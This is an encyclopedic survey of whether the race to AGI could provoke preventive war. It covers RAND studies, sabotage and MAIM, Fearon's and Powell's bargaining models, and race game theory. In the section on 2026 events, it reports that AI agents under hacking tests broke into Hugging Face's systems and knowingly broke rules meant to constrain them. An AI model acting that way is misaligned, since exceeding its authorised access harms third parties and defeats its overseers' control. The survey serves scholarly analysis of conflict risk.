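# Preventive war and the risk of conflict as AGI approaches

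## What preventive war is, and why AGI raises the question

A preventive war is one that a state starts now because its leaders expect the state to grow weaker relative to a rival. Historians and political scientists have long studied such wars in connection with rising powers and new weapons. In recent years, a small group of researchers has asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, could give states the same motive.

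Suppose an intelligence service tells its government that a laboratory in a rival country may be months from AGI. The government's advisers believe, perhaps wrongly, that whoever builds AGI first will soon be able to dictate terms to everyone else. The government can wait, try to catch up, negotiate, or try to stop the rival's programme while it still can. The question is whether it would attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider whether a state might use force to deny a rival the advantages of AGI or to secure them for itself.

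### Prevention and preemption

Politicians often use "preventive" and "preemptive" interchangeably, but scholars distinguish them by what the attacker fears. A preemptive attacker thinks the enemy is about to attack and wants to strike first. The usual example is Israel's air raids on Egyptian airfields in June 1967. Egypt had moved its army into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, and Israeli ministers judged that war was coming within days, though historians still argue over whether Egypt would have attacked. A preventive attacker fears that a rival is growing stronger, even though no attack is imminent. The Athenian historian Thucydides thought the real cause of the war that Sparta and Athens began in 431 BC was the growth of Athenian power and the alarm this caused in Sparta. Negotiation does not easily remove such a fear, because a rising state cannot bind itself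 today not to exploit the greater power it will have later. Theorists call this the commitment problem.

The distinction could blur late in an AGI race. Suppose leaders believed that a rival's AI was about to let it disable their nuclear forces, including their second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack. If they attacked, they would be acting against both a future shift in power and a danger they believed was very close. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), AI policy researcher Miles Brundage warns that leaders in this position may feel an "imperative to strike first".

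In the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND uses a looser term, preventive attack. He defines it as action a state takes, using armed force or related means such as cyberattacks, to weaken an adversary before a possible conflict or to remove a threat altogether. The term excludes ordinary peaceful competition. It suits the AGI case because much of what a government might do to a rival's programme would stop well short of war.

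### How AGI might shift power

Governments rarely consider going to war over a commercial technology. AGI is different because some researchers expect it to set off a chain of consequences, most of which have names in the debate.

Definitions of AGI vary. Most contributors to the RAND collection, according to its editors, have in mind a system that performs a general range of valuable tasks at or above human level, with some autonomy. Mueller's definition also requires that AGI can improve itself and create new applications autonomously. Much of the argument depends on this extra requirement. AI already helps engineers write code and train models. An AI that could do the whole job of an AI researcher could run in many copies at once, and each generation would help design a better one. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe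 a loop that might include the design and manufacture of chips as well as software. The transition from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI is called takeoff, and estimates of its length range from weeks to decades. It would end in superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people in nearly all strategically important tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of field mice. They also report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production before they change anything.

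All of this needs compute, meaning the specialised chips on which developers train and run AI and the data centres that house them. Compute matters especially to the question of war because it is the part of an AI programme that a bomb can most obviously destroy.

A state's lead is the time by which its best AI is ahead of its rival's. The value of a lead depends on how fast takeoff is. A six-month lead would mean little in a takeoff lasting ten years, but might be decisive in one lasting a few weeks. Estimates of both leads and takeoff speed vary widely. A would-be attacker must also consider the window, the period in which an attack could still prevent the feared shift in power.

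The runner-up ultimately fears a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority great enough for one state to impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) adopt a definition that also requires the holder to be able to keep that position indefinitely. They use "trampling" to describe the case a rival would dread most, in which the United States used such an advantage to undermine another country's survival. They are not at all sure that the advantage is attainable, because a state seeking it would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below the level of unacceptable disaster, and several demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once.

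Leaders act on what they believe, so the problem remains despite this doubt. Patell and Guest think the threat may come to preoccupy national security officials as AI improves, even while it remains unsettled whether the threat is technically possible. Mueller argues that, for deterrence, decision-makers' expectations about progress towards AGI matter more than the actual rate of progress. If that is right, a government could fight a preventive war over a capability that its rival would never have obtained. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when neither side knows how far the other has got, and concludes that a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks the speed of the race is itself the danger, because competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety and security.

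### The contenders, and how near AGI may be

Nearly all of this literature concerns the United States and China. Private companies lead AI development in the United States, but Patell and Guest doubt that rivals would see this as separating AGI from the state. The US government has already awarded contracts with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for military uses of AI. Chinese military researchers writing about AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. American political language encourages this view. President Trump has declared, in a line that Rendall and colleagues quote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a congressional commission recommended that the government set up a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

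China's aims are less clear. Rendall and colleagues judge that it does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Mueller raises the possibility that Chinese leaders do not want to stop the American effort at all. They might prefer to let the Americans reach AGI first, copy what they can, and use the technology more effectively. In that case, an attack would be counterproductive and spying would be the priority. Many scenarios of preventive war assume that Beijing sees the race as Washington does.

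Other states appear mostly as bystanders, but Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, asks what Washington would do if an Indian or Emirati project achieved a breakthrough, and what Moscow or Delhi would think if an American company seemed close to one. The Emirati case deserves more attention than it gets, because the usual reason for doubting that the United States and China would attack each other is that both have nuclear weapons, and an AGI project in a state without them would lack that protection. Mueller notes that his analysis extends to non-state attackers, including AI companies that might attack their commercial rivals.

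Estimates of how near the danger is vary with the forecaster and the definition of AGI. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Rendall and colleagues cite, gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have fallen quickly since then. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few writers, including the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his co-authors in *Nature* in 2026, argue that human-level AI already exists. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects the first AGI before President Trump's second term ends in January 2029, according to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, though he has a company to finance, which is a reason to discount his forecast. In the RAND collection, Brundage forecasts AI capable of most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027, while Mueller does not expect AGI before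 the 2030s and adds that armies, economies and governments would need more than a few years to absorb it. Their forecasts differ partly because Mueller's definition of AGI requires that it can improve itself unaided, and an AI could do most office work without that ability.

Events in 2026 have tended to support the shorter estimates, though they don't establish a date. Rendall and colleagues write that the early stages of self-reinforcing improvement are arguably visible already, because AI engineering now depends so much on AI coding agents. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite this as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules meant to constrain them.

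### What a hostile government could do

The mildest measures are economic. The United States openly restricts exports of its most powerful AI chips by law, and under Mueller's definition such controls are probably competition rather than an attack. They can still increase tensions. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise that TIME observed in Paris, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that China had become more likely to invade Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

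The next option is espionage. Copying a rival's trained model narrows its lead without stopping its work, and governments are used to tolerating spying. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect spying to make any advantage in AI short-lived. If they are right, a state that is behind has a less drastic remedy than force.

Sabotage is covert damage to a programme by cyberattack, insiders or agents. Hackers might corrupt a model during training or shut down the data centre that trains it. "Mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) is the claim that rivals will sabotage bids for AI dominance. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, reconstructs the argument as saying that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence, and so will act to avoid this outcome, by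 cyberattack or, if need be, by bombing.

Governments could also target people. Mueller lists assassination as a possible means of attack and includes researchers and investors among the people an attacker might threaten or harm.

The most discussed overt option is kinetic attack, the physical destruction of facilities with bombs, missiles or drones. Possible targets include laboratories, chip plants, data centres, power stations and transmission lines, and one 2026 proposal would have the United States prepare strikes on Chinese data centres. It is unclear whether either country could do enough damage this way. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND analyst, argues that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. General war would be a further escalation.

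A government need not escalate through these measures in order. Mueller suggests that its choice would depend on how destructive and outrageous the act is and how easily the victim could trace it. The source of a missile volley would be obvious, but a failed training run might be sabotage or a bug. Deniability makes the covert options tempting and weakens the threat of punishment. The Hugging Face break-in raises another problem, because a victim could easily blame a state if one company's AI agents broke into a foreign laboratory without orders.

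Most scenarios therefore begin with a limited attack, and the fear is that it will escalate. The victim might retaliate against the attacker's data centres, or treat sabotage as the start of something larger. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that appears harmless. But they think either might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, if the other's AI were plainly improving at runaway speed. Patell and Guest also allow that leaders could accept the danger of nuclear escalation if they believed their country's survival was at stake. Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. In his view, a limited attack becomes a war only if somebody decides that it should, so deterrence could still prevent one after the first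 attack.

### Why the evidence is indirect

No government has yet gone to war over AGI, so researchers rely on theory and historical cases. Theorists ask whether AGI fits general explanations of how shifts in power lead to war. Burdette and Demelash, for example, list the variables that shape the risk of preventive war and consider how each applies to AGI development. Historians can supply cases in which one state feared another's coming weapon, above all the atomic bomb. The comparison with the bomb is useful but strained, because a bomb programme ends in a recognisable device and usually a test that seismographs can detect, whereas an AI programme has no obvious point at which it becomes a threat worth attacking.

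Engineering models can help estimate how many sites an attacker would have to destroy and how long the victim would need to rebuild. They cannot show whether any leader would order the attack. Public proposals and threats are better evidence of what influential people think, but people who publish threats usually want to frighten or persuade, so their threats are poor evidence of what they would do. Forecasters estimate the chance of a great-power war, though there are no past AGI races to check their estimates against.

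War games at least make people choose. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) cites one in which the runners-up in a race to superintelligence regularly resort to direct military conflict. The results of these exercises depend partly on the designers' assumptions. TIME points out that the staff behind Intelligence Rising expect very powerful AI within a few years, think it likely to be dangerous, and built both beliefs into the rules. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, began a series of White House Situation Room meetings at which officials played out American and Chinese moves in an AGI race. The details remain classified, and Sullivan has declined to say how the exercises ended.

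## The bargaining theory of preventive war

War destroys things that both sides want, and leaders generally know this before they start fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) builds a theory on that observation. If two governments can foresee roughly how a war would end, they could agree on that outcome now and avoid the destruction. An explanation of a war between rational governments therefore has to show what stopped them from settling.

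Fearon illustrates the point with two people dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less the $20), so any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both than fighting. Theorists call this set of deals the bargaining range. In general, if a state would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cost it a share *a* of the stakes and its rival a share *b*, both sides prefer peace at any division that gives the state between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*.

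The result assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling for its own sake and that the thing in dispute can be divided, if only by one side paying the other. Fearon considers these assumptions mild, and he concludes that the usual account of preventive war is incomplete. A declining state may do better by attacking now than by waiting, but the rising state doesn't want a war while it is still weak and could offer concessions to avoid one. The account must also explain why such an offer would fail.

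### Why rivals fail to settle

One reason bargaining can fail is that governments can't credibly reveal everything they know about their own strength. Fearon's example is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about the Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. It couldn't just announce this, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining its war plans would have spoiled them. The Russians therefore refused concessions they might have made had they known more.

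Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that explanations based on private information leave out an important class of wars. In the standard models, a government that knew everything about its opponent would always choose to appease it, however much it had to give up. These models fit Britain in 1939 badly. British leaders were unsure of Hitler's aims for years, and better information brought war closer because it convinced them that they could not live with what he wanted. Powell allows that Hitler's own uncertainty about British resolve probably affected when the war began, but he thinks Hitler would have fought Britain eventually.

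A commitment problem can cause preventive war even when each side knows exactly how strong the other is and what it wants, because no court can hold a rising state to its promises. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect an invasion. His example is the 1991 Gulf War. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but controlling so much oil would have given it great bargaining power over the Americans.

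Fearon also considered disputes over things that governments can't divide, such as a throne, though he doubted that many disputes are like this. Powell treats these cases as commitment problems too. Two states that both want an indivisible prize could hold a lottery with the same odds as a war, and both would be better off because nothing would be destroyed. The obstacle is that the loser could still fight.

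### When a power shift leads to war

A declining state will not attack over every loss of relative power, because war is costly and the loss may be small. The models can be used to work out how large the loss must be to prompt an attack.

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 every year, for ever. Both value a benefit next year at δ times the same benefit now, where δ is somewhat less than 1. The whole stream of prizes is therefore worth 1/(1 − δ), which is ten years' worth of the prize if δ = 0.9. The winner of a war gets the whole stream, but the war destroys a share d of it. Let p be the declining state's chance of winning now and p′ its lower chance from next year onwards. Fighting now is worth p(1 − d)/(1 − δ) to the declining state.

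If the declining state waits, the rising state can offer it the whole prize this year, which is worth 1. The rising state can't credibly offer such terms for later years. Assume for now that, once it has grown stronger, it concedes only as much as the declining state could get by fighting at that point, which is p′(1 − d)/(1 − δ). Since this comes a year later, it counts for δ times as much. The declining state attacks if fighting now is worth more than the two parts of the peaceful alternative together:

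p(1 − d)/(1 − δ) > 1 + δp′(1 − d)/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives a simpler condition:

p(1 − d) > (1 − δ) + δp′(1 − d)

If a declining state has an even chance of winning today (p = 0.5), war destroys a fifth of the prize (d = 0.2) and δ = 0.9, then the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.1 + 0.72p′. War comes if p′ falls below about 0.42, so a small drop in the chance of winning, from 50% to 40%, would be enough.

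The destruction war causes also limits when a declining state attacks. Even a state that expects to have no chance of winning later (p′ = 0) attacks only if 0.5(1 − d) is greater than 0.1, so war would have to destroy less than 80% of the prize. With δ = 0.99 the limit rises to 98%, because a patient state gives little weight to the single year in which its rival can offer it everything. A nuclear war might destroy more than that, but whether a limited attack exceeds the limit depends on how likely leaders think it is to become nuclear.

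These numbers rest on the assumption that the rising state takes all the gains from avoiding a later war. Fearon's model has this feature, because the rising state makes the demands and the other can only accept or fight. (He counts the cost of war as a single loss, whereas Powell's version, used here, makes it a share of the prize.) In Powell's main example the declining state makes the offers instead. It then concedes only what the rising state could win by force and keeps everything else, including the share d that a war would have destroyed. Its later income is d + p′(1 − d) a year, and it attacks only if

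p(1 − d) > (1 − δ) + δ[d + p′(1 − d)]

With the same numbers, p′ must now fall below about 0.17. The table shows both versions for a state with an even chance of winning today.

| Who gains from avoiding the later war | δ | War if p′ falls below (d = 0.2) | No shift justifies war if d exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising state | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Rising state | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Declining state | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
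| Declining state | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

In the example with δ = 0.9, a state whose chance of winning a war is about to fall from 50% to 30% will fight if it expects its rival to drive a hard bargain afterwards, but stay at peace if it expects to keep a strong bargaining position. Powell describes bargaining power as a cushion against adverse shifts. A declining state with reliable allies, or with trade its rival needs, would have more of this cushion, though the model includes neither.

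Under Powell's general condition, war is certain however the two sides bargain if the amount the rising state could secure by fighting grows, within one period, by more than the value that peace would save. For very patient states this becomes (p − p′)(1 − d) > d, where p and p′ are the declining state's chances of winning now and one period later, and d is the share of the disputed value that war destroys. If d = 0.2, the declining state's chances must fall by more than 25 percentage points.

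The same reasoning applies to preemptive attacks. A government that waits gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which shifts some power to the opponent. If states are patient and d = 0.2, war becomes certain once a state's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher when it strikes first than when it is struck first. Powell extends the argument to concessions that strengthen the rival, such as the Czechoslovak territory that Britain and France agreed at Munich in 1938 to let Germany take.

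### Ways out

States may be able to ease the commitment problem. Fearon points out that a rising state may want to give up some of its new strength to avoid being attacked. European governments in the age of balance-of-power diplomacy did something similar when they let rivals take compensating territory. The declining state could also solve the problem if it could commit to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms, which would preserve its bargaining position, but it usually can't make that promise convincingly either.

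*Hedging for Better Bets*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, considers a declining state that doesn't know whether the rising state's goals conflict with its own. If the decliner adopts moderate containment, a hostile riser gains less by pretending to be friendly. Cooperation then becomes better evidence of good intentions, which can dissuade the decliner from war even when the shift in power is large. Preventive war is rational in this model only when the decliner knows that the two sides' goals are incompatible. In Fearon's model, the two sides understand each other perfectly, and the only problem is the bargain they will reach in the future. Whether reassurance can work therefore depends partly on how uncertain the decliner is about the riser's intentions.

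War can also occur without a shift in power. Powell notes that deterring an enemy forever is expensive, and a state may prefer one war to paying for arms indefinitely. As an example, Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the indefinite cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Slantchev's (2005) lecture notes, *The Causes of War*, list these "costs of peace" as a separate mechanism.

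### Secret programmes and the speed of the shift

In the models so far, power shifts by itself, as it might through faster economic growth, and everyone can see it coming. Debs and Monteiro (2014) object in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts result from military investments that governments choose to make, and threats can deter such investments. If a rival's investment is perfectly visible, the threat of preventive war is enough to stop it, and the war never takes place. A government that would lose more from war than from the shift in power can't make this threat believable, but it also has no reason to attack.

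Secrecy removes this protection. A state that thinks its programme will go unnoticed may try to finish the new weapon before its adversary can respond. The adversary knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the programme exists. Debs and Monteiro thus attribute preventive war largely to poor information, while Fearon and Powell attribute it to the inability to make credible promises. Both problems can contribute to the same war, since a government that trusted its rival's promises would worry less about what the rival was hiding. But they require different remedies. Inspection would do a great deal to prevent wars over hidden programmes but very little to prevent wars over a shift in power that both sides can see and neither can stop.

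*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) adds time to the bargaining theory. In its model, one state may run a nuclear programme, which another can monitor only imperfectly. If the two can't reach a deal, the second state attacks only once the weapon seems imminent. It waits because the programme may stall, which would make war unnecessary. The outcome depends on luck, since neither side controls when the programme will advance or when the second state will learn of it. The second state may be surprised by a finished bomb, or may attack a programme that was further from success than it seemed.

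Bas and Coe prove that, in their model, the danger of war ends once the rival has nuclear weapons, because the watching state then offers it terms that reflect its new strength. This result follows from how they set up the game and depends on both sides knowing that the weapon exists, which would be harder to establish with AGI.

The speed of a shift matters as much as its size. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning will fall from 50% to 10%, with d = 0.2 and δ = 0.9 as before. In both versions of the calculation, war follows if the whole fall happens in one year but not if it happens in ten equal yearly steps. In the slow case, the state loses only four percentage points each year, and its rival can make concessions that year that are worth more than the loss. The rising state can therefore keep the peace one year at a time, without ever making a promise that it would later want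 to break.

### Rising and declining powers in history

Scholars were studying shifts in power long before anyone wrote down these conditions. A. F. K. Organski's *World Politics* (1958) argued that major war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger draws level with the dominant state, and Organski expected the challenger to start it. Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) argued instead that the strongest military power starts the war, because its leaders expect a steep and unavoidable decline. Copeland's theory is closer to the bargaining models, in which the state with the most to lose from waiting attacks. Organski's challenger has less reason to hurry, since its position will improve if it waits.

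Organski tested his view with Jacek Kugler in *The War Ledger* (1980). Among the leading contenders since the late nineteenth century, they found war in about half of the cases in which one state overtook another, and in none of the cases without overtaking. If this is right, overtaking is something like a necessary condition for the largest wars, but not a sufficient one. The number of cases was very small, however.

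Graham Allison of Harvard reached a wider public with *Destined for War* (2017), which calls the danger the "Thucydides trap". He and his colleagues identified sixteen cases in the past five hundred years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and counted twelve that ended in war. This count has become a standard way to describe the risk of war between the United States and China, but it deserves less confidence than it gets.

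Critics have attacked the coding of the cases. One of the twelve is the war between the United States and Japan, although the American economy in 1941 was several times the size of Japan's and Japan was in no position to overtake it. Another is the Crimean War, although Russia was not about to displace Britain and France. Allison's Harvard colleague Joseph Nye has objected that the First World War was not simply a contest between an established Britain and a rising Germany, because Germany had already overtaken Britain and was itself afraid of Russia. Germany was thus rising relative to Britain and declining relative to Russia, so it is hard to infer from the outcome which fear mattered.

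Recoding two or three cases would not change the proportion much. Selection bias is a more serious problem, because Allison's team looked for rivalries that were already historically prominent, and a rivalry is more likely to be prominent if it ended in a war. Even if the sixteen cases were a fair and independent sample, twelve wars would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between about one half and nine tenths. The shifts in power also may not have caused the wars that happened during them.

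Historians have the same disagreement about motives. A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". Jack Levy, who in 1987 published one of the first systematic studies of the preventive motive, concluded that it is rarely sufficient to cause a war. Both could be right if leaders often fear decline but seldom go to war for that reason alone. Fearon takes a middle position on July 1914, arguing that fear of decline did not cause the war by itself but made Berlin much more willing to risk war. Germany's leaders feared Russia's growing army, and Russia could not have credibly promised to restrain itself in the Balkans later. But German leaders also seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

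Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, raise a more general doubt about whether these histories fit the models, because economic growth almost never shifts power as quickly as the models require. China's economy has been gaining on America's for more than forty years, which resembles the slow case above, in which yearly concessions keep the peace. A technological breakthrough that changed the balance in a year or two would resemble the fast case, as few of the historical examples do. Allison's record may therefore overstate or understate the risk of war over AGI.

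### From conditions to probabilities

The models show when a rational government would attack, but not how often such a situation arises, and they leave out much of what happens inside governments. Powell includes some of this. He describes a ruling faction that has to share the benefits of peace with its domestic rivals and expects a victory to strengthen its hold on power. Such a faction may choose war to get a larger share of a smaller total, even though the country as a whole loses. War becomes more attractive to it as victory becomes more likely, fighting less destructive and holding office more valuable. Fearon accepts that irrational leaders and domestic politics are important causes of war, but he sets them aside to find out what could cause a war without them.

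Fearon also anticipated the objection that his causes are always present. States can never fully bind themselves and always have secrets, so neither fact explains why war broke out in one year and not in another. He replied that researchers must describe the mechanisms before they can identify the circumstances that set them off, such as a large shift in power or a low cost of fighting. Erik Gartzke was less hopeful, arguing in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is much like explaining why a tossed coin landed heads.

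The worked example partly supports his pessimism. If the rising state takes the gains, a government that expects its chances to fall from 50% to 45% would keep the peace, and one that expects them to fall to 40% would attack. No intelligence service could reliably distinguish between those two declines in advance, and the government would also have to guess what the war would destroy and how hard its rival would bargain afterwards.

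## Expected gains from AGI, and whether the leader could promise restraint

In the bargaining models, a declining state attacks when it expects to lose more than peace could make up for. Nobody can yet measure that loss for AGI, because no state has acquired the technology and used it against another. Governments have to guess how much a rival would gain, and that guess largely determines whether an attack looks worthwhile.

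Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival's AGI project will lead to its own subjugation, and a 50% chance that an attack would permanently stop the project. Suppose it also considers subjugation and nuclear war equally bad. Given those beliefs, attacking is the better choice if the chance that it leads to nuclear war is below one in three. If the government instead puts the chance of subjugation at 10%, that limit falls to about one in twenty, even though the rival's project is the same. These numbers are invented, and most leaders would probably fear a nuclear war more than a speculative defeat.

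A false belief can prevent a war as well as start one. IAPS expects Chinese intelligence to follow American AI closely enough for Beijing to judge fairly accurately whether an American superintelligence would disempower China. But it notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that scaling up today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong and do not change their minds, Beijing might see no reason to attack a project that threatened it.

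This puts people who advise governments on AI in an awkward position. Most people would say that advisers should tell officials how powerful AI may become, but officials who believe it may be more willing to attack. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, describes this problem as a trap in the newsletter issue *Import AI 430*.

### Keeping a monopoly and preventing one

Burdette and Demelash identify four variables that shape the risk of a preventive attack:

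- the character of the expected shift in power
- how well the available means of attack would work
- what those means would cost
- how far leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable

The last variable covers more than war, because leaders may also expect the rival to make excessive demands once it is stronger. In the bargaining models, this fear makes states fight over smaller shifts in power.

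They think the danger is greatest when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if those leaders also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from getting there first. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, as most technologies have, a state that is behind can expect to catch up and has less reason to use force.

Burdette and Demelash use three scenarios to examine how these pressures might lead to war. They conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. RAND also published the study under the title *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The summary of that version makes the comparison for preventive attacks, which can include limited strikes, instead of preventive war.

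The comparison is surprising because much of the debate concerns the runner-up, which has the most to fear. The four variables suggest an explanation. A state without AGI would have to base an attack on a forecast, and its leaders may doubt that the technology will arrive or that it will matter as much as its promoters claim. A state that already has AGI knows what it can do. It may also have better means of attack, such as AI-written cyberweapons that could cripple a rival's programme without bombing it. If AGI confers military superiority, the holder also has less to fear from retaliation. It can therefore expect to lose less in a war than the runner-up would, and might fight to prevent a loss of power that the runner-up would accept.

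There is a good argument against Burdette and Demelash's ranking. A state that loses its monopoly may only return to rough equality with its rival, whereas a state that fails to prevent a rival's monopoly may fear for its survival. The runner-up therefore has the stronger motive to attack, though the monopolist has better means. The ranking is plausible if leaders mostly act when they think an attack will succeed, but it is less convincing for a government that believes it has nothing to lose.

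The study's estimate of the overall risk is low because leaders would need to hold several beliefs at once. They would have to think that AGI would shift power decisively and irrevocably, that it would leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on destroying them, that force could prevent this, and that the fighting would not grow into a general war that ruined them anyway. Only then, in the study's phrase, might they "roll the iron dice". The estimate is a judgement based on scenarios, and "low" is not quantified. The beliefs are also likely to occur together, since a government terrified of its rival's AI may persuade itself that a limited strike would stay limited.

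Burdette also wrote about the subject with Karl Mueller and two other colleagues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. According to RAND's summary, the article covers six ways in which AI might contribute to a war, including preventive war. According to its title, AI probably won't do so. Because its authorship overlaps with that of the earlier work, the article adds little independent support. Patell and Guest place Burdette and his colleagues at the low end of the published estimates of the risk, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who introduced the idea of MAIM, at the high end.

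### Does the case for racing imply a war?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence undermine the case for racing. People who want the United States to race usually assume that the first state to develop superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to protect their survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what a rival would then do.

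A rational rival would see the American project as a threat to its existence, mainly because a decisive advantage over a nuclear power would have to include the ability to escape its retaliation. The rival would know that it could act only before the project succeeded. An all-out nuclear exchange would be as bad for it as losing the race, but it might think it could keep a limited attack with cyberweapons, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons from escalating. Advocates of racing have given foreign planners some cause for alarm. Katzke and Futerman point to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2024 of a coalition of democracies using AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991".

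They see three conditions under which the United States could race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not have realized what superintelligence would mean, but then they would not be racing either, and the United States would lose its main reason to race. The United States might hide its progress, but a project on that scale would leave traces in its power use, supply chains and the movements of its researchers. Or the rivals might think they had a good chance of winning, which would require a race so close that neither side could slow down for safety without risking a loss.

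If rivals can steal the trained models, they can keep up, and the United States gains little from racing. If security is tight enough to stop them, they have more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman rightly present this as a dilemma for the racing state. But theft is also a fourth way to avoid war, because rivals who can keep up by stealing models have less reason to attack.

The argument has other gaps. If states care most about survival, they also have a reason not to attack a nuclear power, so the conclusion depends on how a government weighs two dangers that it cannot measure. Katzke and Futerman also reason that a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap, because rivals would keep pace with gradual progress or step in to stop it. But a rival might get no clear warning of a sudden leap. It would have to attack early, when it saw data centres being built, and its leaders would then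 be least sure that the threat was real.

Anyone who argues that the United States must race because superintelligence would be decisive has to accept that a rival who also expects it to be decisive has a motive to attack. This argument does not apply to people who want AI mainly for economic growth, and it does not show that leaders in Beijing or Moscow expect superintelligence to be decisive.

### Trust, cheating and sabotage

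Katzke and Futerman go on to describe the race as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side would rather cooperate if it expects the other to do so. In their payoffs, two states that both refrain from building superintelligence get 10 each, and two that race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. (Their table lists these last two payoffs in the reverse of the usual order, but the text makes the meaning clear.)

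With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will hold back too. This is why Katzke and Futerman believe that imperfect verification could be enough. They doubt that a promise alone could work, because no realistic penalty for breaking it would outweigh a state's survival. Inspection only has to convince each side that the other isn't cheating, without changing what either side wants.

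The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. Katzke and Futerman set it so low because they think a lone racer would still risk war, losing control of its AI and a dangerous concentration of power at home. A government that thought it could handle those risks would set it higher. At 9, the government would hold back only if it were at least 50% confident that its rival would too. At 12, it would race whatever it expected the rival to do, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

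*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two identical countries that choose between a normal pace of development and an accelerated one that neglects risk. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff *A*, and the other receives *B*, the benefit of adopting the technology afterwards. If the countries believe that the advantage of being first outweighs the added risk, both accelerate, even though both might be better off if they slowed down together. The model assumes that coming second always has some benefit (*B* > 0). That suits a commercial race, but it leaves out the outcome that might provoke a war, in which the second country loses its independence.

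*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a game between the United States and China in which hostile action is possible. Mutual cooperation gives both countries the highest economic growth, but if the game is played only once, the equilibrium is for both to adopt a policy of sabotage.

The reasoning is the same as in a prisoner's dilemma, and the numbers above can illustrate it if "racing" becomes "sabotage". A state whose rival cooperates gets 12 by sabotaging it and 10 by leaving it alone. A state whose rival is already sabotaging it gets 1 by sabotaging the rival too and 0 by not doing so. Sabotage is better either way, so both states get 1 when they could have had 10. These figures are illustrative and are not Root's.

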